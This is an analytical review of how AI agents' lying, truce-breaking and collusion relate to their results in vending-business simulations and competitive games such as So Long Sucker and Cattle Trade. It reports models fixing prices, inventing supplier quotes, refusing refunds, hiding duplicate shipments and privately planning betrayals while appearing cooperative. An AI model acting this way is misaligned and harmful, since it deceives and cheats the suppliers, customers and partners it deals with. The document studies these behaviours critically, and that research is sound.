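The three models that played in July were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The balances below are approximate figures from TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article. TechFeed doesn't say whether they are averages over all six games. TechRepublic gives the same counts of broken truces.

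| Model | Final balance | Gap to the field average | Broken truces, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | +$1,533 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | +$1,133 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | −$2,667 | 1 |

Opus 5 broke 11 of the 14 truces and finished well above the field average of about $5,867, but behind a rival that broke only two. Opus 5 beat the average because Kimi K3 did so badly.

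On these figures, Opus 5 came second, although RuntimeWire wrote in a headline that it had colluded with its rivals "to win a year-long business simulation". The $11,182 that some coverage gave as its result against the other models is its average score when playing alone. Inc. Russia, a business news site, correctly reports the two tests separately.

The $400 gap between first and second place is too small to mean much. Andon Labs lists solo averages of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5 and $9,619 ± $1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ± figures are the typical spread between runs, and Arena games vary as much, the difference between the two models over six games would have a margin of error of about $2,000.

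Kimi K3 broke the fewest truces and finished last, but the betrayals reported so far don't explain its last-place finish. Opus 5 ended one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. The silence was deceptive because Kimi still believed the agreement held. But a player that turns $500 into $7,000 over a year earns about $125 a week on average, so one lost week can explain only a small part of a $4,000 gap.

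### Breaking a truce by one cent

GPT-5.6 Sol made the first price-fixing proposal in July. It suggested a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks, which cost $1.50 each, and then cut its own price to $2.14. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for undercutting.

A one-cent cut can matter this much because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and divide their purchases equally among sellers with the same price:

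| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.60 after a price war | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Sol gains $12.70 on the first day by breaking its word. If its rivals match the price and stop there, Sol loses only 10 cents a day afterwards, and those losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. If they start a price war that lowers everyone's price to $1.60, Sol loses $5.50 a day and has lost its gain by the third day. But its rivals lose just as much in a price war, so Sol remains $19.20 ahead of each of them. Breaking a truce can therefore help a model finish first even when it earns less than it would have by keeping the truce.

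Sol could have charged $2.14 without proposing an agreement, so its false promise helped only if its rivals would otherwise have charged less than $2.15, or if Sol learned from the agreement exactly which price to undercut.

Opus 5 later made a similar false promise when it offered to end the price war. According to TechFeed, its private reasoning recorded a plan to appear cooperative while undercutting on the products with the highest margins. This is clear evidence of deception, because Opus already planned to break the truce when it made the offer. The reported totals don't show how many of its 11 broken truces it planned in advance to break. Some may have been responses to a rival's price cut, as when it matched Sol's $2.14.

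Opus also rejected one price floor because it might break the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels, yet it proposed that the competitors divide the market by selling different products, which would also restrict competition. It started selling goods wholesale and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

### Price-fixing raises the average too

Models can all earn more by agreeing on prices, without deceiving one another. The blog Claude World reports that in an Arena game in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 also deceived its rivals directly. It steered them to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

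Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agreement in which Claude Opus 4.8 raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. For a drink that costs the seller $1.50 and sells for $2.15, that increase would raise the price to $2.88 and the profit from 65 cents to $1.38. The seller would earn more unless it lost more than half its sales.

Comparing a player with the field average can hide the gain from a price agreement. If an agreement earns each of three members an extra $1,000, the field average also rises by $1,000, and each member's distance from the average stays the same. Andon Labs confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its July games. These agreements may have earned it a good deal of money without improving its position. To measure their value, researchers would need to run the same games with agreements between rivals blocked.

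Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in June in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 proposed every price agreement and finished behind both competitors. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these proposals, but GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted it a lower price.

GPT-5.5 may have done well partly because the other two were colluding. When two sellers agree to charge more, a third that stays out can win most of the customers by charging slightly less, even if both sellers keep to their agreement.

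In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but each of its emails was also more than twice as likely as one from Opus 4.8 to be about coordinating prices.

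### Models that won or lost without lying to suppliers

GPT-5.5 also earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in an Arena round earlier in the year. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, which GPT-5.5 always paid and Opus 4.7 never did. Refusing refunds could save a useful amount, since two hundred refunds of $2 would cost $400 over the year, but GPT-5.5 still earned more. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels in this round.

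Andon Labs found none of the deceptive behavior in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena and did much worse alone than earlier Opus models. These results are consistent with honesty reducing profits, but they don't establish it.

Most of the problems Andon Labs describes have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and didn't lower the price even after sales stopped.

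Honesty may have contributed to Opus 4.8's weak negotiating. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half of what Opus 4.8 paid. Opus 4.7's invented quotes could explain part of the difference, but so could persistence or a better choice of supplier.

Opus 4.8's solo score also rose substantially when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model writes before acting, from "Max" to "High", though the score stayed below Opus 4.7's. According to Andon, the model filled its working memory faster at the higher setting, so the software had to condense its history more often and the model lost more information. At least part of the shortfall therefore came from the reasoning setting rather than from honesty.

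### Ahead alone, behind in company

In two rounds, the Claude model outscored its GPT rival when each ran alone but earned less in the Arena. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 alone, compared with $7,524 for GPT-5.5. In July, Opus 5 had a smaller solo lead of $1,563 over GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol finished slightly ahead in the Arena.

Competition may be part of the reason. A model that uses a false quote to save 35 cents on each soda keeps the whole saving if customers can't buy elsewhere. In the Arena, a rival's lower price may force it to pass some of the saving on to customers, as competition lowered prices in the market for credence goods. Rivals might also stop cooperating with a model that breaks its agreements. But these models differ in many other ways, including how they set prices, and there are too few Arena results to tell these explanations apart.

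The solo scores don't show a clear advantage for models that lie to suppliers. The table includes nine models whose dealings with suppliers Andon Labs or others have described:

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
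| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied averaged $10,723, and the three honest ones averaged $10,886. Adding Opus 4.8 to the honest group and Fable 5 to the group that lied would lower both averages, since neither model is in the leaderboard's top ten, where tenth place is $7,343. The comparison also mixes old and new models, and all the honest models in the table come from OpenAI.

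GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Andon Labs says it is the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers. It is hard to tell whether lying contributed to the increase, because GPT-6 Astra, which Andon says never lied, earned $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol. Changes within the Claude family are also hard to interpret. Opus 5 took part in collusion, while Opus 5.5 rejected it about 30 times and never took part. Opus 5.5's solo score was $1,947 lower than Opus 5's, but giving up collusion can't have caused that drop, because a model playing alone has nobody to collude with.

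### September: all three deceived suppliers

In September, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 played four Arena games. Andon Labs reports that none colluded but all three deceived suppliers.

| Model | Average balance | Gap to the field average | Other reported misconduct, Arena or solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | +$1,679 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
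| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | −$757 | Refused customer refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | −$921 | Lied to rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in the most ways and finished last, though only $164 behind Opus 5.5. All three lied, so the round provides no evidence of how a liar does against an honest rival. Andon Labs describes examples of misconduct but gives no lie rate, so it is also unclear which model lied most often.

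Hiding a duplicate shipment is deception by omission, since the supplier believes it sent the goods only once. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that hiding duplicate shipments was its policy, so it didn't just overlook the extra stock.

### What a false quote can buy

Negotiations with suppliers give the most direct evidence of how much money an agent can gain by lying. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

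If Opus bought 1,000 sodas from the second supplier, it would save $350 compared with the old price, almost 4% of its average solo balance. The lie was worth that much only if the supplier wouldn't have offered an honest customer $1.00 a soda. If an honest request would have brought the price down to $1.10, the lie was worth only $100.

On another occasion, Opus 5.5 invented a price history. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed the distributor had supplied it for months, when the distributor had done so for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 made a smaller change. It asked one wholesaler to reduce its price from $2.55 to $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the first was already charging $2.45.

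Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a supplier to cut its price by 40% by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from it and from nobody else, although Opus had also ordered from the supplier's competitors. An agent loses nothing by falsely promising future business to a supplier it already plans to leave, but Opus also gained little from the discount, because it placed only one more order.

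In each of these cases a gain followed a lie, but none includes an honest request to the same supplier for comparison. Andon Labs also chose the cases as examples of misconduct, so suppliers may have rejected many other false quotes that it did not report. A model that wrote more emails would also have had more chances to find a supplier who accepted a false quote.

### Why no round measures the gain from lying

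In every round, the honest and dishonest players were different models, and no model also played the same rivals while instructed to be honest.

That comparison would take many more games than Andon Labs has run. If single Arena games vary by about $2,100, roughly the figure listed for Opus 5's solo runs, detecting a $400 difference would require about 210 games with each version, or 420 in total. Andon Labs puts the API fees for one solo year at $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 420 games would cost about $200,000 for an Opus 5.5 player or $44,000 for GPT-6 Sol, excluding the fees for any rivals.

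TechFeed reports that in July management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so a model that lied or broke a truce risked only its rivals' reactions. Fining models for each proven false quote or secretly broken truce could change how often they lied and which of them won. The agents also knew they were in a simulation, and Fable 5's reasoning mentioned this when it considered leaving customers unpaid. The results may therefore overstate how often the same models would cheat real customers.

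Replaying individual negotiations would take less compute than replaying whole years. For example, Opus 5.5 falsely told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas. Researchers could compare 50 supplier replies to this lie with 50 replies to an honest request for the same price, though this would leave out any later harm the lie did to the business.

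## Elimination and trading games: how the heaviest deceivers end

The 2026 results for the heaviest deceivers are mixed. In So Long Sucker, an elimination game, the model with the most recorded manipulation won most of the long games. In the card game *Cattle Trade*, the language model that bluffed most came last. Deception ought to be riskier in an elimination game than in a vending business, because a player who loses an ally may be out within a few turns, while a business that loses a rival's trust can keep selling drinks until the year is over.

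### Why every alliance in So Long Sucker ends

Players in So Long Sucker take turns placing colored chips on piles. A player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips has to ask the others for help and is eliminated if nobody helps. Only the last player left wins, so no alliance can survive to the end.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), self-published on the game's website, reports 162 games from January 2026. In 146 of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash played OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. In the other 16, four copies of Gemini played one another. The models could write notes that the other players never saw. In one note, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. Meanwhile, it told Yellow that the two of them could "both win".

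Gemini's most distinctive trick was an "alliance bank". It offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping, promised to return them once the board was clear, and later declared the bank closed. According to the article, Gemini never technically lied, but the promise was a lie if Gemini already meant to keep the chips when it made it.

### Win rates with and without talk

Four equally good players would each win 25% of games. The article's main finding is that GPT-OSS's win rate fell from 67% in short games, with three chips per player, to 10% in long games, with seven, while Gemini's rose from 9% to 90%. The article concludes that deception becomes more effective as games become more complex.

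These figures compare silent short games with long games in which players could talk. The detailed results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a page under the name of an AI safety research group, separate the two:

| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
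| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini won 70% of long games without sending a message, so most of its advantage in those games didn't depend on false statements. The percentages fit 10 long games in each mode, which would mean talking added two wins, from seven to nine, a difference small enough that it could easily be luck.

Talk made a clearer difference in short games. The percentages are consistent with 43 games in each mode, which would mean that with talk, Gemini's wins rose from 4 to 15 and GPT-OSS's fell from 29 to 14. This is the study's best evidence that Gemini gained from what it said. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from deception, because talking also let Gemini make honest proposals.

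### Gemini and Kimi

If planning betrayals were enough to win, Kimi K2 should have done well too. The table combines the short and long talking games, and sets the wins beside the study's counts of each model's behavior:

| Model | Wins in 53 talking games | "Gaslighting" phrases | Private notes | Private contradictions | Alliance proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 (45%) | 237 | 89 | 41 | 23 |
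| GPT-OSS 120B | 15 (28%) | 45 | 0 | 9 | 156 |
| Kimi K2 | 7 (13%) | 12 | 307 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7 (13%) | 8 | 116 | 19 | 18 |

A private contradiction occurs when a model's notes conflict with its public messages. Kimi had almost as many as Gemini and won less than a third as often. It also mentioned betrayal 335 times, though that count could include mentions of possible betrayal by other players.

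The contradiction counts aren't fully consistent. The four counts add up to the study's reported total of 107, but nine of those are attributed to GPT-OSS, which never wrote a private note and so can't have contradicted one. Without those nine, the total is 98. One page reports 107 contradictions for 146 games, and another reports the same number for 162 games, which include 16 that Gemini played against itself. Both pages also report 4,768 messages, although Gemini did talk in those 16 games, so the second page probably repeats totals from the first 146.

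The count of gaslighting phrases shows that Gemini argued in a pushy way, but it can't be used as a lie rate. Gemini's 237 phrases were "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). A player who says "look at the board" may be pointing out something true.

Against copies of itself, Gemini never mentioned an alliance bank and referred to taking fair turns 377 times. The article interprets this as a sign that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. It also notes that the four copies won about equally often, but identical players would do that whether or not they deceived one another.

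### The same models against people

In a follow-up with the same title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), 605 people each completed a game against three AI players. The people won 88.4% of the games, so each AI player had about a 4% chance of winning on average, compared with 25% if all four players were equally skilled. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%, Kimi 3.5%, GPT-OSS 2.1% and Qwen3 9.4%.

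The follow-up argues that AI deception works on other AI models but makes the deceiver a target for people. Its evidence is that Kimi suffered 51.1% of the captures that people made, while Qwen3, which won most often, suffered only 3.9%. But Kimi held about 55% of the AI seats in the teams that the article lists, so people captured from it slightly less than its share. Qwen3 held about 6%, so people did target it somewhat less than the others, but its 9.4% win rate amounts to only about nine wins.

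All the AI players did badly, however they talked. They aimed 86% of their captures at one another, compared with the 67% expected from choosing opponents at random while all four players remained. This infighting would have helped the human player even if no model had lied.

### Bluffing with worthless cards

In *Cattle Trade*, players bluff with cards instead of words. They collect sets of four animals, and a player's final score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three medium-value sets can beat two high-value ones. Each player starts with money cards totaling 90 coins, including two cards worth zero.

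A player can challenge anyone who owns the same kind of animal by placing money cards face down. The opponent sees how many cards there are, but not their value, and can either take the money and give up the animal or counter with a face-down offer. After a counter, the players swap offers and the one who offered more wins the animal. A bluff is an offer made only of zero-value cards. If the opponent accepts, the bluffer gets the animal for nothing, but a counter of just 10 coins defeats the bluff.

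Suppose the animal is worth 100 coins to both players. A successful bluff gains 100. A bluff that meets a 10-coin counter loses an animal worth 100 and brings in 10 coins, for a loss of 90. Bluffing therefore pays on average only if the opponent accepts more than 47% of the time. If the typical counter is 50 coins, a failed bluff loses only 50, and the threshold drops to 33%.

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven language models and three hand-written programs. The table covers the 98 games used for their main ranking. The skill rating reflects how often a player finished ahead of its opponents.

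| Player | Skill rating | Share of offers worth zero | Share of others' offers accepted | Points per coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 36.3% | 1.77 |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 | 27.0% | 0.0% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 32.1% | 1.46 |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 | 23.0% | 34.8% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 44.3% | 0.80 |
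| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 45.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 28.6% | 0.74 |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 | 30.6% | 14.8% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 26.4% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 51.1% | 0.23 |

Among the seven language models, those that bluffed more ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.84 between bluff rate and skill. Müller and Müller report that an earlier workshop version of the study, with 33 games and six models, also concluded that pure bluffing strategies underperform. But a player can bluff often and still play well. TrackerAgent, one of the programs, bluffed three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash and ranked second. With all ten players included, the correlation shrinks to −0.40.

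The count also includes worthless offers that deceive nobody. Gemini 3 Flash made some of its zero offers to opponents that had run out of money. Such an opponent can only tie a zero offer, and the challenger wins after three ties, so the challenger gets the animal even if the opponent knows the offer is zero.

### What went with rank in Cattle Trade

Müller and Müller found that rank was more closely associated with efficient spending, staying within budget and bidding harder late in the game than with any single skill. Part of the link with efficiency is automatic, because they measure efficiency as the final score divided by the coins spent, so a higher score raises both efficiency and rank. The links with budgeting and late bidding don't have this problem. The three programs never bid more money than they had, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did in 1.2% of auctions, the highest rate, and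 had to reveal its money to everyone each time. It also bid as aggressively early in the game as late, whereas Gemini 3 Flash bid about ten times more aggressively in the late game.

Simple programs that kept accurate records could beat most of the models. TrackerAgent records every card that changes hands, estimates how much each opponent can pay and bids just above that. It never accepts a face-down offer, so nobody can bluff it. The language models received the same observations as text, but none kept track as reliably. They were also inexpensive and set to low reasoning effort, and Müller and Müller caution that stronger settings might remove some of the errors.

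### Bluffs, diversions and backstabs

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) study a larger game in which twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry, clean industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. Each agent has about five neighbors and can take some of a weaker neighbor's industry by attacking it. An agent with no industry left is eliminated. Industry and uncovered military forces also use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses.

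In most of the runs, agents told their neighbors whom they would attack in the next turn, if anyone. The researchers then compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did:

| Type of lie | Declaration | Next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Will attack a neighbor | Attacks nobody |
| Diversion | Will attack one neighbor | Attacks another |
| Backstab | Won't attack | Attacks |

Declarations were false 44% of the time when the prompt said nothing about lying and 65% when it allowed lying. Allowing lying doubled diversions, from 17% of declarations to 34%, while backstabs never exceeded about 2%. Some of the false declarations may be changes of plan, since a declared target could build up its forces or be eliminated before the next turn, but it is harder to explain the increase when lying was allowed as changes of plan.

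Agents in the populations that were allowed to lie survived more often. The effect of remembering reputations, which meant showing each agent how truthful its neighbors had been, was smaller:

| Lying allowed | Reputations shown | Agents surviving | Biosphere left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 26% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 40% | 46% |
| No | Yes | 32% | 54% |
| Yes | Yes | 47% | 61% |

The biosphere never ran out when reputations were shown, but it ran out in 13% of runs without them. Agents lied about as often either way, but backstabbed less when reputations were shown. When agents were allowed to lie, there were more attacks, about 345 per run instead of 312 to 321, but more agents survived. One possible reason is that a false threat makes the target defend itself without any fighting, though the study doesn't test this.

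All 20 agents in a run had the same permission, so the gain in survival is a result for the whole population, not for the agents that lied. Truthful agents may have survived more often than those that lied in every run. Researchers could settle this from the records, which contain every declaration, every attack and the turn in which each agent was eliminated.

An agent can also survive without winning. When agents couldn't make declarations, 65% reportedly survived, but the biosphere ran out in 40% of those runs and everyone lost. The 65% must therefore include agents that were still alive when the biosphere ran out. With declarations, 35% survived, but the biosphere ran out in 7% of runs.

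### Five possible reasons for a bad finish

When a heavy deceiver does finish badly, the lies may have caused the result, or both may have the same cause. Each explanation predicts something different in a turn-by-turn record:

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Retaliation | Victims turn on the liar after they discover the lie |
| Lost partners | The liar gets fewer deals or less help, even from players it never deceived |
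| Lies nobody believes | Other players act as they would have without the lie |
| Poor play | The liar also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with deception |
| Already losing | The lies begin after the setback |

### Retaliation and lost partners

Language models do sometimes retaliate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests this in a game where two agents each choose a quantity. In round 6, the researchers made one agent's partner betray it by raising the partner's quantity to 5.625. The agent responded with 5.0. When they cut the partner's quantity to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75.

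The paper's equations fit a market in which a seller of *x* units earns *x* × (15 − *x* − *y*) when the other sells *y*. If both sellers limit themselves to 3.75 units, each earns 28.1. A seller who raises its quantity to 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75 earns 31.6, a gain of 3.5. If the partner then sells 5.0, the betrayer earns 24.6, which is 3.5 less than under cooperation, so one round of retaliation cancels the gain. The conciliatory round, in which the betrayer sells 2.5 units, reduces its earnings by at least another 6.3. When no later round remained, the agent chose the most profitable quantity, as theory predicts.

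The technology news site 404 Media reports in *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* that Gemini models also did relatively worse in longer repeated games, because their betrayals often led opponents to stop trusting them permanently. OpenAI's more cooperative models had some advantage in those games. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4 switched to permanent defection after a single bad experience.

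These results concern uncooperative moves, which a player can make without saying anything false. They show that betrayal can leave a player worse off when the partner responds, but not that lying makes the response harsher. Retaliation is also unreliable. The Llama agents that kept ordering the cheap dish in the Diner's Dilemma barely punished anyone, and Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price truces and still beat the field average.

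In the ten-round promise games, lying sometimes became much less common. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their promises in the first round of the public goods game, but at most about one in ten by the end. They suggest that the agents learned from poor results, but note that the pattern could also come from how the agents respond to the prompt. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's lie rate rose from 10% to more than 30%, apparently because other agents kept volunteering. If so, a heavy deceiver's final lie rate would depend partly on how the other agents treated it.

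It is harder to tell whether deceivers lose partners. In a two-player game, refusing to cooperate both punishes a deceiver and deprives it of a partner, so the repeated-game results can't separate the two effects. The game So Long Sucker should be a good test, because a player without chips depends on someone's goodwill, and known betrayers might find nobody willing to help. The published results don't include how often players asked for help or who refused. In the sustainability game, showing reputations barely changed the number of attacks, so there is no sign of a general campaign against liars. But attacks could have shifted from honest agents to dishonest ones without changing the total.

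### Lies that nobody believes

Sending a message that nobody believes doesn't lower the sender's payoff, so disbelief alone can explain why a liar gains nothing but not why it loses. This is consistent with the results for bidders that lied more when permitted but won hardly any more contracts.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports a similar result for *Among Us*. In this game, a few hidden impostors eliminate the other players, who try to identify the impostors and vote them out. In 1,100 games between copies of the small model Llama 3.2, the impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and rarely made outright false claims. How often they deceived was not reliably linked to whether they won. The amount of talk also made little difference, and the number of impostors and the number of players voted out mattered much more.

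In *Cattle Trade*, a bluffer who is not believed can lose an animal. Every bluff against TrackerAgent fails, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepts about half of the offers it receives. Comparing each model's bluffs against these two opponents would show directly how much the value of a bluff depends on how readily the opponent believes it, but Müller and Müller report bluff and acceptance rates only as averages over all opponents.

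In So Long Sucker, GPT-OSS made 156 alliance proposals and won one of the ten long games that allowed talking. The results page calls this desperation, but GPT-OSS made so many proposals mainly because it talked more. It sent 62% of all the messages and made about five proposals per 100 messages, compared with four for the other three models combined. Without a record of which proposals the other models accepted, nobody can tell whether that talk was wasted.

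### Poor play that also produces lies

Kimi's results in So Long Sucker fit this explanation best. It won only 3 of the 53 short and long games without talk, where it could not send false messages, and 7 of the 53 with talk. If its lies had turned other players against it, it should have won less often with talk. Kimi was probably a weak player that also planned a lot of betrayals.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a similar case. It bluffed more than the other language models in *Cattle Trade*, but it also bid more than it could pay, spent about 1,200 coins per completed set compared with 600 to 750 for the top players, and made challenges with no money left. These mistakes would have put it near the bottom even if it had never bluffed. TrackerAgent had a slightly higher bluff rate but did well by keeping track of everyone's money.

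Shi and colleagues attribute many of the unprofitable broken promises in their fishing and bar games to errors in reasoning about thresholds. In those cases, the same error causes both the broken promise and the low payoff.

### Lying because one is already losing

In *Among Us*, Milkowski and Weninger found that deception increased when players came under suspicion. An impostor under suspicion is closer to being voted out, so this is fairly direct evidence that danger can come before deception. On its own, this pattern should make losers look more deceptive than winners, but they found no reliable difference. The effect may be small, or deception under pressure may have saved some impostors who would otherwise have lost, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

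Scarcity had a similar effect in Shi's settlement simulation, where false claims became more common as supplies ran down. In *Cattle Trade*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite often overspent on bad bids and then challenged opponents when it could offer only zeros, so in its case poor play is hard to separate from already losing.

Researchers could separate these explanations using the game's logs, which record every offer along with each player's cards and money. They could take positions in which the challenger had enough coins for a real offer, match those where it bluffed with similar ones where it paid, and compare the final scores. If bluffers still did worse from equal positions, a lack of money couldn't be the reason. Replaying the same positions with one strong program making every later decision would also remove the effect of poor play.
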